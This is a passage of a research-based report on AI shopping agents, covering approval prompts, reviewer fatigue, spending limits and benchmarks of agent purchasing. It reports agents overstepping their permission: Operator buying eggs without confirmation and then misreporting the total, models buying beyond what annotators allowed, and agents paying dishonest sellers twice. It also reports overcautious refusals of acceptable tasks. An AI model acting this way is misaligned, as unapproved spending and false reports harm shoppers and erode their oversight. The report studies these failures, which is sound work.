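The other agents fell in between, and each had a gap. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked for approval by default and let users switch on a model that reviewed actions for them, but only for a whole session, not for individual tools. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but it sometimes went ahead without asking when set to "Needs approval". Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked for access to a folder, but users couldn't withdraw that access later in the same session.

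Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 other designs proposed by academic researchers. None fully achieved all three qualities they looked for: little work for the user, precisely specified rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time.

ChatGPT Wallet requests approval as often as ChatGPT's chat mode did, but its approval step is harder to bypass. The card network issues the payment token only after the user approves, so a dot can't charge the card before then, even if it misreads or ignores an instruction to ask first. This protection covers only cards in the wallet. The launch coverage doesn't address whether a dot would also ask before using a card the shopper had already saved with a retailer.

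Michael and Roesner's main worry about constant approval is that it wears people out. They cite earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts ignored warnings or granted more access than they should have.

### Attention as a limited resource

If approvals wear people out, asking more often could make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary agents, one that asks its human reviewer about five actions a day and one that asks about 500. By the 300th harmless request, the second agent's reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and will probably let through a dangerous request that comes next, because the unnecessary questions have used up some of the attention needed to catch it.

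Turan simulated this trade-off. A program gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews reaches that floor at the 65th.

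A high threshold lets the program pass dangerous actions without asking, while a low one overloads the reviewer. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the program asked about everything, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of all actions. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to ask about 72% of actions, which cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 39% to 22%.

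These figures come from a model in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. It is also unclear which actions were dangerous. Turan labelled them alone, and three language-model personas, used as stand-ins for human reviewers, reached only moderate agreement on the same set, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

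Turan also limits the argument to subjective judgements whose consequences emerge later. It does not apply to bank fraud, where investigators can eventually establish the truth and a bank can use whichever predictor is more accurate. Shopping involves both kinds of judgement. A bank can often find out whether a thief placed an order, but there may be no correct answer to whether a shopper who asked for "gifts for a ceramics lover" should have refused the glazing kit.

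Yan's results suggest that tiredness is not the main problem with approving purchases. At 18 requests, Turan's simulated reviewer would be well within a capacity of 25 and would have caught all seven overreach actions. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of them. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Stronger evidence is that Yan's participants who received 10 or 11 requests blocked no more overreach than those who received 18. The groups differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test of fatigue, but it doesn't support the idea that just asking less often would make people more careful.

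Turan's formula has no term for rest, either. Someone who approves three orders a week has days to recover between them. Habit might build up instead of fatigue, because after a year of orders that were all fine, she has less reason to read the next one. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects roughly this and seems to welcome it. He told Ortutay and Sweet to imagine approving purchases a thousand times, after which the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" A thousand approvals would take more than six years at three orders a week, or under three years at one a day. Neither Yan's 11-minute sessions nor Turan's simulation can show how carefully people read after that long.

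### Reasons to keep asking

An approval step that misses 40% of overreach is still much better than none. Yan's simulated assistant attempted all seven overreach actions with every participant, so without the power to refuse, each would have paid for $37 of unrequested extras. Participants who were asked to approve every action ended up with about $12 worth on average. That reduction is reasonably worth eight seconds per decision, and it would be more so if the extras had been expensive.

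Approval is also hard to replace with a simple spending rule. The ride to the airport, which participants needed, cost $35, more than either the insurance or the lounge pass. Any limit on the size of a single purchase that allowed the ride would have allowed both extras too, and a ban on spending would have blocked the ride. A person can easily see that she asked for a ride and not for lounge access. By contrast, none of the assigned tasks required reading private messages, so a ban on reading them would have stopped all of that overreach without blocking any of the tasks. Most participants still chose to have the assistant ask.

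Turan's argument itself supports asking users to approve purchases, provided that the agent asks about little else. An agent may open dozens of web pages and compare many products before it pays once. One question at the point of payment takes very little of the user's attention and comes just before they could lose money. Coding agents that ask about one command after another take up far more of a programmer's attention.

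The screen would probably work better if it repeated the shopper's original request beside the order and marked anything she didn't ask for. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals, an agent could propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one person while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan's experiment didn't test any of these ideas, and a countdown would suit returnable shoes better than a non-refundable flight.

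Forestell's thousand approvals would be a poor reason to stop asking for approval unless somebody had checked that the shopper was reading the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who disagree with an agent less and less may be growing more acquiescent while the agent gets no better. It also proposes planting known errors to see whether users catch them. A wallet company could occasionally show a shopper an order with a $12 add-on that she hadn't requested, and reveal the test before charging her card. If she nearly always caught the add-on, her past approvals would be decent evidence that the agent buys what she wants. If she usually missed it, her approvals would be very weak evidence about the agent and would give her little protection, so she would need safeguards that work even when she isn't paying attention.

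## Spending limits and permission given in advance

A spending limit can protect a shopper who has stopped reading what she approves. If the retailer or the card issuer enforces it, the limit holds even when the agent makes a mistake. But companies mostly offer limits to let agents buy without asking, which takes away her chance to catch a mistake before she pays.

### What a person can permit in advance

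The simplest standing permission is a spending cap. A cap can apply to one order, to a period such as a month, or to everything the agent ever spends. An agent that buys something every week with a $100 cap on each order could spend $5,200 in a year. If the $100 were a total, the agent would soon have to ask for more.

A shopper can also restrict the agent to a category, such as groceries. This stops it from booking flights, but one category can include both safe and risky purchases. According to Digital Commerce 360, Walmart's Daniel Danker said that vitamin and protein supplements were the two items people bought most from Walmart in ChatGPT. Reordering the same protein powder carries little risk, but a new supplement that costs no more could react badly with the shopper's medicine.

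A list of permitted merchants stops an agent from paying fake shops and unknown sellers, but it also makes the shopper more dependent on the merchants she has chosen. When Meta's Muse agent passes a shopping list to Walmart, Walmart finds the matching products. As Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* points out, Walmart hasn't said how it ranks products for an agent or whether any are paid placements.

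An expiry date ends a permission that the shopper might otherwise forget. It suits jobs with a natural end, such as buying Christmas presents, but doesn't prevent a bad purchase before that date.

In a survey covered by Talk Business & Politics, 61% of respondents wanted a "panic button" that would halt a transaction instantly, and more than half wanted spending alerts that gave them time to veto the purchase. A veto works only if the shopper sees the alert in time, so it depends on her attention much as an approval screen does.

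An order can meet all of these limits and still be wrong. A pair of shoes in the wrong size can cost less than the cap, belong to the right category, come from an approved shop and arrive before the permission expires. The limits reduce the damage from a wrong order, and a cap on total spending sets a maximum for it.

### What is live and what is planned

Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), published on 21 October, introduced Agent Profiles, which give each agent its own profile inside the customer's account. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy up to "a spending limit they set – for example, $50, $100 or $200", according to the announcement as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (2026). The three amounts are examples, although Digiday made them sound like the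 only options.

Walmart compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, and customers can delete a profile at any time. It is unclear whether the limit applies to each order or to the agent's total spending. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reports that the agent can spend up to the chosen amount without seeking approval each time, which could mean either.

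Muse was the first outside agent to use the system. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) dates Walmart's release to 24 November, while etailment's *Walmart* (2026), from a German trade site, puts the start a day earlier. It describes an early, invitation-only beta that Walmart can suspend at any time. Inside Walmart's gateway for agents, Muse may complete a checkout alone if it stays within the customer's limits, though Walmart can still require an extra approval. Outside the gateway, Walmart requires a person to approve every purchase by an agent.

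Tom's Guide's hands-on account, *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*, gives a slightly different picture. Shoppers set their spending limit when they add the first product, but the article says they will still have to approve the purchase. When the writer asked Muse for a gift for a husband who does a lot of yard work, it paused to show several items, some of which he already had. Perhaps Muse asks for consent even where Walmart doesn't require it, or the writer had chosen to approve every purchase. Walmart allows level 4 purchases, where an agent pays within set limits without asking, but it isn't clear that many people have made one.

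Most of the other limits are still plans.

| Company | Permission in advance | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | A spending limit chosen by the customer | Live for Muse, in a beta by invitation |
| OpenAI | Rules by amount, category or period in ChatGPT Wallet | Planned; users approve every purchase for now |
| Visa | An agent that offers to stop checking after many approvals | An executive's prediction |
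| OnePay, Walmart's payments business | Spending limits, merchant restrictions and controls on reuse, for Google's agents | Announced |
| Anthropic | None reported for its Claude Duet agent, which buys with the user's approval | In preview since 21 October |

The OnePay entry comes from EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol*. "Reuse" presumably means whether an agent can use the same permission more than once. The Visa entry is Jack Forestell's remark about a shopper with a thousand past approvals.

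It is also unclear how many shoppers want to give an agent permission in advance. In Yan's experiment, 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules for an assistant chose to have it ask before spending money. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people and found that 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

### When an agent should ask

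Whether a question is worth asking depends on four quantities: the chance p that the order is wrong, the chance d that the user notices the mistake when asked, the loss L she couldn't recover afterwards, and the burden c of interrupting her.

If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the shopper bears the cost c every time. She stops a fraction d of the wrong orders, so the expected loss from the remaining ones is p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is the better choice when

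c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. The kettle costs $40, and its L of $10 covers return postage and a little of the shopper's time. The ticket costs $300, and she couldn't get any of it back.

| Purchase | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable kettle | 5% | 60% | $10 | $0.30 | $0.50 | Buy without asking |
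| Non-refundable ticket | 5% | 60% | $300 | $9.00 | $0.50 | Ask |

The result for the kettle depends on the assumption that a question costs the user fifty cents. Yan's participants took about eight seconds over each decision, which is worth roughly four cents at $20 an hour. If that time were the only cost, the agent should ask about the kettle too. Fifty cents is reasonable for a message that interrupts dinner, but probably too much for a question to someone already chatting with the agent, so an agent could save its minor questions for the next conversation.

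The result for the ticket is much more robust, since asking would be worthwhile even if the shopper noticed only one mistake in 25. But asking gives her little protection if she can rarely answer correctly. If d were 5% because the approval screen didn't show the baggage rules that caused the problem, asking would reduce her expected loss only from $15 to $14.25. The agent would do better to check the rules itself or look for a refundable fare. The formula compares only asking with buying, so it leaves out these options.

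The formula also shows why a single price cap is crude. With p at 5%, d at 60% and c at 50 cents, the agent should ask whenever the unrecovered loss exceeds about $17. That means asking above a price of about $67 if returning the item costs a quarter of its price, but above $17 if the sale is final. A $50 cap would be too strict for the returnable item and too loose for the final sale. Capping the amount that the shopper could not get back would make more sense. Walmart's regular return policy applies to what Muse buys there, so the possible loss on a Muse order is usually less than its price.

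Two simplifications in the formula could change the answer. It treats a 5% chance of losing $300 as equivalent to a certain loss of $15, but for someone with $350 in the bank, that risk is far worse than losing $15. It also assumes that people never refuse an order they would have wanted. Yan's participants refused about 6% of the necessary actions when the assistant asked about everything, and each such refusal makes asking less worthwhile.

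Frequent questions may also make the shopper less likely to notice a mistake, so one question can reduce the value of another. Suppose she buys 20 items like the kettle and one ticket in a month. An agent that asks only about the ticket saves her $8.50 on average, after the cost of interrupting her. Now suppose it asks about all 21 purchases, and the extra questions lower d from 60% to 40%. The question about the ticket is now worth $5.50, and each of the other 20 costs her 30 cents more than it saves. The 21 questions together leave her 50 cents worse off than no questions at all.

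That drop in d is also invented, and neither Turan's simulation nor Yan's experiment shows that it happens. But if d does fall, it will fall for the expensive purchases as well as the cheap ones.

### Preference and permission

An agent that follows such a rule has to judge how likely an order is to be wrong and how bad that would be. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested whether language models stop where people would want them to.

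They distinguish how well a product fits a person's preferences from how far an agent may go towards buying it without asking. Their example is a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes. An agent finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe, which fits her preferences closely. Whether it should buy the sneaker without asking depends on whether the product information settles her concern, whether she can return the shoes, how the price compares with her limit, and whether there is any real hurry. These factors correspond fairly well to the formula. Poor information raises p, a final sale raises L, and real time pressure increases the harm from waiting for an answer.

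The researchers drew shoppers' concerns from real reviews. For clothing, they found 15 Amazon shoppers who had repeatedly mentioned one concern, such as fit. For hotels, they took five sets of concerns, such as quiet rooms, from Booking.com reviews. They wrote the shopping situations themselves. The first version of each had only favourable conditions: a product to the shopper's taste, clear information about her concern, the option to return it for about $8 in postage, a normal price and plenty of stock. Most of the other versions changed one of these conditions and kept the product the same, so a change in a model's decision could be traced to that edit. Some versions combined several problems.

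Fifteen people judged 270 cases. One labelled every case and the other 14 labelled 60 each, for a total of 1,110 labels. For each case, they chose the most they would let the agent do on its own: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. They role-played the shopper described and made no real purchases. They came from the researchers' professional and academic network. Two of the paper's authors supplied 30% of the labels, but the main results held when the team left those labels out.

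Sixteen models from four companies then handled the same kinds of case under five standing instructions. The most cautious instruction was to ask if there was any doubt, and the most permissive was to buy the best match without checking.

To measure overreach, Shimizu and colleagues put the three actions in order and counted how many steps a model went beyond each annotator's limit. Overreach is the average of max(0, a − h), where a is the model's action and h is the annotator's limit. A model scores one if it buys when the annotator wanted to confirm first, two if it buys when she would have refused, and zero if it stops at or before her limit. Overcaution is the average of max(0, h − a), which counts how many steps a model stopped short of the limit.

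Under the two most cautious instructions, the models' average overreach on clothing ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. Under the most permissive one, four models exceeded 0.85: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-4-Scout. Google's Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overreached least, but they were also the most overcautious, with overcaution scores of up to 0.61.

Some of this overreach is the model following the user's instructions. The annotators' labels didn't vary with the five instructions, so even when a user has told the model not to check in, the measure compares its behavior with the labels of people who never said that. A shopper who gives that instruction and means it has changed what the agent may do without asking her.

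People were also reluctant to let the agent buy when every condition was in its favour. In these cases, annotators withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 labels and chose "confirm first" in 33 of those. This may reflect a real wish for control, but no agent would later interrupt the annotators for confirmation, so c in the formula was zero for them. The guidelines warned them against excessive caution, but people who had to answer the agent's questions might still choose "confirm first" less often.

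### Budgets and final sales

A stated budget had by far the clearest effect on the models. Every case gave a price limit for the type of product. Under the three more permissive instructions, the models went ahead with the purchase in 91% to 99% of cases at prices from 12% to 90% of the limit, with no consistent drop as the price rose. At 120% of the limit, the purchase rate across all sixteen models was 0.4%. Even models that had bought every time below the limit made no purchases above it.

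This is encouraging for simple caps, because it suggests that current models will usually obey one when they can see that the price exceeds it. But the test was easy. The researchers told the models how the price compared with the limit, so the models didn't have to add tax or delivery, and no seller tried to talk them into spending more. The researchers also added the test after the main experiment and tried only one price above the limit. A payment token with a maximum amount is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't rely on the model to calculate the total.

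The results below the limit are less reassuring. A shopper may set a $200 limit just to allow for an occasional large purchase, but these models would probably buy something for $180 about as readily as something for $24. The two cautious instructions were the only ones that made the models hold back as the price approached the limit. Under the second most cautious instruction, they went ahead with 72% of clothing purchases at the lowest price and 49% at the highest.

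Final-sale terms had a much weaker effect than the budget. Under the most cautious instruction, the models declined to buy 92% of final-sale clothes and 81% of non-refundable hotel rooms. Under the most permissive one, they declined only 17% and 10%. Yet people agreed on this condition more than any other, and nearly everyone wanted to confirm first. Making a returnable item final sale can raise L from a few dollars to the full price, so it should be one of the strongest influences on whether a model asks, but the models took much less account of it under the permissive instruction.

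Even under the most permissive instruction, the models declined about 60% of purchases for which the product information was absent or contradictory. In 60% of the cases where they did buy on such information, the same model had already marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. A low-stock warning raised the share of purchases on poor information by 12 percentage points.

The models also bought 89% of products that the case described as a poor match for the shopper's taste. Of the labels people gave these products, 24% were "don't buy", 47% "confirm first" and 29% "buy automatically". Someone buying socks may not care about the pattern, so an agent doesn't always need to stop at a poor match, but it should ask for clarification more often than these models did, which was almost never.

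### A second model as a check

The models often recorded a problem and carried on, so Shimizu and colleagues tried a separate, cheaper model as a check. They gave it the shopper's main concern and the product information, but not her instruction to the agent. If the information didn't settle the concern, the check replaced the purchase with a question to her.

The researchers applied this check to decisions the models had already made. It eliminated purchases on poor information for all sixteen models under all five instructions. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agents had confirmed every purchase. Only 2% of purchases on adequate information triggered a question. Relying on each buying model's own reading of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the purchases on poor information.

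The perfect score is less impressive because the checker looked for exactly the defect that the researchers had introduced. Its verdicts matched their labels in 96% of cases, and it read short passages written for the experiment rather than a shop's product pages. It also ignored every other risk. It would pass a non-refundable ticket with a clear and complete description, even though the shopper might have chosen the wrong week. A fixed rule that the agent must always ask before making a non-refundable purchase would be a simpler and probably more reliable safeguard against that mistake than another model.

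### Learning where one person draws the line

A check on product information applies the same standard to everybody, but people want different things. The annotators' agreement was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about price and taste.

Shimizu and colleagues therefore tried to use each person's own answers to learn which automatic purchases she would allow. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate how much each condition, such as a final sale, changes the chance that she will allow one. With 30 to 40 answers from each person, the method predicted her decisions in other cases with a median accuracy of 79% and a range of 61% to 93% across people.

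This shows that some of the disagreement was consistent, because random answers would not have helped predict the rest. But nobody judged the same case twice, so it is unclear how consistently each person drew the line. The gain over a simple guess is also modest. In a related comparison, always predicting a person's most common answer was right 68% of the time.

The more important errors for a shopper are purchases that the learned line would allow but she would have stopped. In the best version, the annotator had authorised only 65% of the purchases the system would have allowed, and would have wanted to confirm or refuse the rest. Choosing whichever of 80 combinations of model and instruction best fitted her earlier answers did worse, at 48%.

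Limits learned from a person's choices in one market may be of little use in another. Shimizu and colleagues tested this with the one annotator who had labelled all 270 cases, a member of the research team. The system predicted which of three answers this person gave with 83% to 91% accuracy when it learned from and predicted the same market, either clothing or hotels. When it learned from one market and predicted the other, accuracy fell to 31% or 32%, about the same as random guessing. One person's labels can't show how common this is, but the whole group also treated the two markets differently, allowing automatic purchase for 50% of hotel labels and 25% of clothing labels.

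A commercial agent would presumably have to learn from approvals, because few shoppers would label 40 imaginary orders. At three purchases a week, collecting 40 approvals for one type of product would take about three months. Approvals would also be less informative than the annotators' answers, because they show that a shopper was willing to buy something, but not that she would have been happy for the agent to buy it without asking. An agent that learned from the approvals in Yan's experiment would learn to buy without asking even when shoppers would have wanted to be asked.

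Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's answers into a short written policy and gave it to the models, and every model improved. In cases where the annotator hadn't authorised an automatic purchase, Gemini-3.1-Pro bought 42% of the time without the policy and 11% with it, while Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 87% to 48%. The models also became more hesitant, and the share of permitted purchases they failed to make rose from 15% to 36%.

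These improvements may be smaller in a real shop, since the researchers tested each policy on the same cases they had used to derive it. Even so, models broke the written policies far more often than they exceeded a stated budget. A policy with several conditions leaves more to interpret than a single number does. The retailer or the payment system may therefore need to enforce limits on categories and return terms, while instructions in ordinary language can cover preferences where an occasional mistake is tolerable.

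### Real goods and no sign-off

The people in these experiments had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to real delegation. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a Claude agent with $100 to spend in a marketplace for the employees' belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then spent a week advertising, haggling and closing deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

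This standing permission was fairly tight. The agents could spend only up to the budget and only during that week, and they could trade only with agents representing colleagues. The employees later exchanged the goods in person, and Anthropic paid each person their budget as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Survey respondents rated the deals' fairness, on average, near the middle of a seven-point scale, where either end meant the deal was unfair to one side. Of these respondents, 46% told Anthropic they would pay for such a service.

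One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Shimizu and colleagues distinguish between a product that matches someone's taste and a good purchase, and the snowboard was an excellent match but a poor purchase. A spending limit did not prevent it, but he would almost certainly have rejected the snowboard if the agent had asked. Another agent spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself. It had the authority to do so because its owner had said it could buy itself a gift for under $5.

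Approval would have done less to protect people from a bad price. Anthropic ran three extra copies of the marketplace, in which the agents negotiated but nobody exchanged goods. In two of them, it randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across the four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so these differences are sizeable.

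The participants mostly didn't notice, and gave deals by the two models almost the same fairness scores, 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. In the formula, the chance of noticing a slightly bad price was close to zero, so asking these people to approve each deal would probably not have saved them much money.

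The setting was unusually safe. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they were spending their employer's money in deals with colleagues. Anthropic added that the lack of human sign-off doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

Anthropic's staff pushed Claude harder in an earlier experiment, in which it ran an office shop. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money over time and that employees goaded Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The two experiments used different models and gave them different jobs, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the shop's results are a reason to doubt that agents would do as well against sellers trying to exploit them.

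A spending cap also wouldn't have protected the employees' belongings in Project Deal. In one of the extra markets, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while in another, an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. The $100 budget limited what an agent could spend, but an owner would have needed to set a minimum sale price to avoid the lower price.

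## Observed purchasing errors and what would have stopped them

In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post technology columnist who had only asked it to find some. Fowler described the purchase in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. Operator made several mistakes in the order, and Fowler reconstructed most of them.

### Eggs without permission

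Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he didn't think about the credit cards he had saved with them. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it he was fine with adding more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

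Operator chose eggs at $13.19 and added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee. Delivery, service and bag fees brought the total to $31.43, the amount the AI Incident Database lists. Operator told Fowler the total was $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

Operator treated a question as an order, paid without asking and then reported the wrong total. Its choice of shop is harder to fault, because Fowler would have had to spend at least $20 at Mercato too, before any delivery fee. The difference in total cost was therefore smaller than the difference in egg prices.

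The part of OpenAI's standing instructions published in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) required Operator to get the user's final confirmation before submitting a purchase, though not before adding items to a cart. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so the egg purchase was probably not the only time Operator failed to ask.

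An approval step enforced by the payment system would have caught this purchase. ChatGPT Wallet's approval step would not have, because it covers only cards in the wallet, and Operator paid with a card that Fowler had saved at Instacart. An agent that can log in to a shop may already be able to pay with a card saved there.

A spending limit would have stopped the order only if it was low. A $25 cap enforced by Instacart would have blocked it, but a $50 cap, the smallest example Walmart gives for its own limits, would have let it through. Fowler's case for a refund would also have been awkward, since Instacart had processed exactly what his account ordered.

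### OpenAI's tests of Operator

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) had reported a test of a version of the agent without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks OpenAI expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe.

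One of those five was a wrong item in a food delivery order. The others were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 100 tasks were purchases, so the results don't give an error rate for shopping.

OpenAI also tested whether the version with safeguards asked for confirmation when it should. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked 92% of the time on average. It failed to ask in about one case in 12, which makes Fowler's experience less surprising.

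According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. That is very close to 92%, so OpenAI may have assumed that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked only about 60% of the overreach. If Operator's users had done no better, confirmations would have stopped about 55% of its mistakes (0.92 × 0.60). The true figure could be higher, because a wrong dish is easier to recognise as a mistake than $12 travel insurance.

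OpenAI required confirmation for some tasks and prohibited others. It let Operator buy shoes with the user's consent but barred it from trading stocks, and it trained the model to refuse banking transactions. In a test with synthetic examples, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to turn down.

These results are now out of date. In May 2025, OpenAI released a version of Operator based on its o3 model. In OpenAI's tests, the new version wrongly refused 13% of acceptable tasks, down from 30%, and refused 100% of prohibited financial activities, up from 97%. Two months later, OpenAI combined Operator's browsing with its research tool (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). AARP, an American organisation for older people, quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT will ask permission before actions such as making a purchase.

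But agents still sometimes skip the question, as Anthropic's Claude did in Michael and Roesner's 2026 tests of agents outside shopping.

### Payment errors by current models

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, tested 12 newer models in November 2026. They work for BlockRun, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs the gateway that gave the agents access to the models. The agents had to buy data for financial questions from simulated sellers, stay within a budget and submit an expense report. They paid in USDC, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar, through a system for paying per web request. Software compared each payment with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's report.

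Each model attempted 80 payment tasks, 26 of which were designed mainly to test it against dishonest sellers. Of the 960 attempts, 175 failed. A payment or budget error occurred in 119 of these failures, or 12% of all attempts. The table gives the main reason for each failure and the nearest equivalent in a shop.

| Main reason for failure | Attempts | Nearest equivalent for a shopper |
|---|---|---|
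| Paid twice for the same data | 55 | A second charge for one order |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 | A higher price at checkout than on the product page |
| Gave the wrong final answer | 25 | Little: the agent misused what it had bought |
| Relied on wrong, untraceable or undelivered data | 12 | The wrong parcel, or none at all, recorded as received |
| Used an expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 | An old price, or a shop the user hadn't allowed |
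| Submitted an incorrect expense report | 10 | A false total, as with the eggs |
| Did not finish | 8 | An abandoned order |

The differences between models matter more than the average. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, Astra passed all 26 and the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed two.

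Choosing a trusted company isn't enough either, because its models can behave differently from one another. When a seller demanded a second payment for data the agent already had, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

Sonnet passed all 27 tasks that mainly tested budgeting. Shimizu and colleagues also found that models almost never exceeded a stated limit. Obeying a budget and resisting a dishonest seller seem to be separate skills, so a good record on the first is weak evidence of the second.

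One pair of purchases also shows why an error rate is a poor measure of loss. Opus and Sonnet had both bought 12 items at a tenth of a cent each when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid another tenth of a cent, spent 1.3 cents in total and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the filing from another seller for a full cent, spent 2.2 cents and passed. Most clients would want an agent that refuses to pay twice, but here the agent that refused spent 0.9 cents more, which is nine times what Sonnet lost to the scam.

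The benchmark's headline figure needs similar care. Chen and colleagues estimate that the models wasted between $21.00 and $70.80 of every $100. To calculate this, they assume that half the spending goes on the payment tasks and half on a separate set of 76 research questions:

W = 50 × r(payments) + 50 × r(research)

Here r is the wasted share of the cost, including the cost of running the model. A failed payment task counts as 100% wasted, while a research answer that scores 80 out of 100 counts as 20% wasted. For Claude Fable 5.2, the wasted share was 2.7% for payment tasks and 39.2% for research, which gives about $21 per $100. But $19.60 of that comes from imperfect research answers, and nearly all of that $19.60 is the price of running the model. The $21 figure therefore doesn't mean a shopper would lose $21 of every $100 to bad purchases.

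The payment results also have limits. The sums were tiny, each model attempted each task only once, and none of the tasks was an ordinary consumer purchase. Cryptocurrency payments are also harder to reverse than card payments. The test is therefore best read as a comparison between models and a list of tricks that still work on some of them.

### How sellers influence an agent

A dishonest seller can get an agent to overpay without hacking it. In Chen and colleagues' test, agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases (48%) where a seller asked for a second payment. They accepted a price above the seller's own listed price in 60 of 343 cases (17%). These two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller's trap worked. An agent could avoid both by checking its receipts and comparing the quoted price with the listed one.

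The two tricks need different safeguards. A single-use payment token like the one OpenAI specified for Instant Checkout would block a second charge on the same token, even if the agent agreed to pay. The seller would have to persuade the agent to start a new purchase, which would bring up a new approval screen. But the token wouldn't prevent an overcharge on the first purchase. If the shopper approves a total of $60 without knowing that the product page listed $50, the token will allow the $60 charge.

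Shimizu and colleagues tested whether models avoid buying from unfamiliar sellers. They presented a product that was otherwise a sensible purchase, saying only that its seller had no ratings. Gemini-3.1-Pro never bought it, and two Gemini-2.5 models bought it 23% and 27% of the time. The models that bought it most often did so at least 93% of the time.

In another version, the product was also suspiciously cheap, with no explanation. The more careful models refused it however permissive the user's instructions were, while the others became less cautious as the instructions relaxed. People were also divided. Of their 62 judgements, 24 were to refuse, 23 to confirm first and 15 to buy automatically. A list of approved merchants would exclude the unrated seller, so neither the agent nor the shopper would have to judge the offer.

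Honest sellers can also influence agents by changing how they present a product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced a way to measure this. An agent that reads both text and images shops in a mock online store where researchers can change anything on the pages. They vary the pages at random to find out which changes cause the agent to choose a different product. This method suits shopping because there is often no single correct choice. If moving a listing changes the agent's choice while the product and price stay the same, the agent is responding to something that probably shouldn't matter to the buyer.

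According to the same paper, sellers are likely to use their own AI systems to tune listings for shopping agents. Magentic Marketplace, another simulation, models how whole markets of agents behave. Both address the problem that sellers can keep changing their pages until the agents respond, which tests with a fixed set of tricks will miss. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found manipulative page designs steer agents more readily than they steer people.

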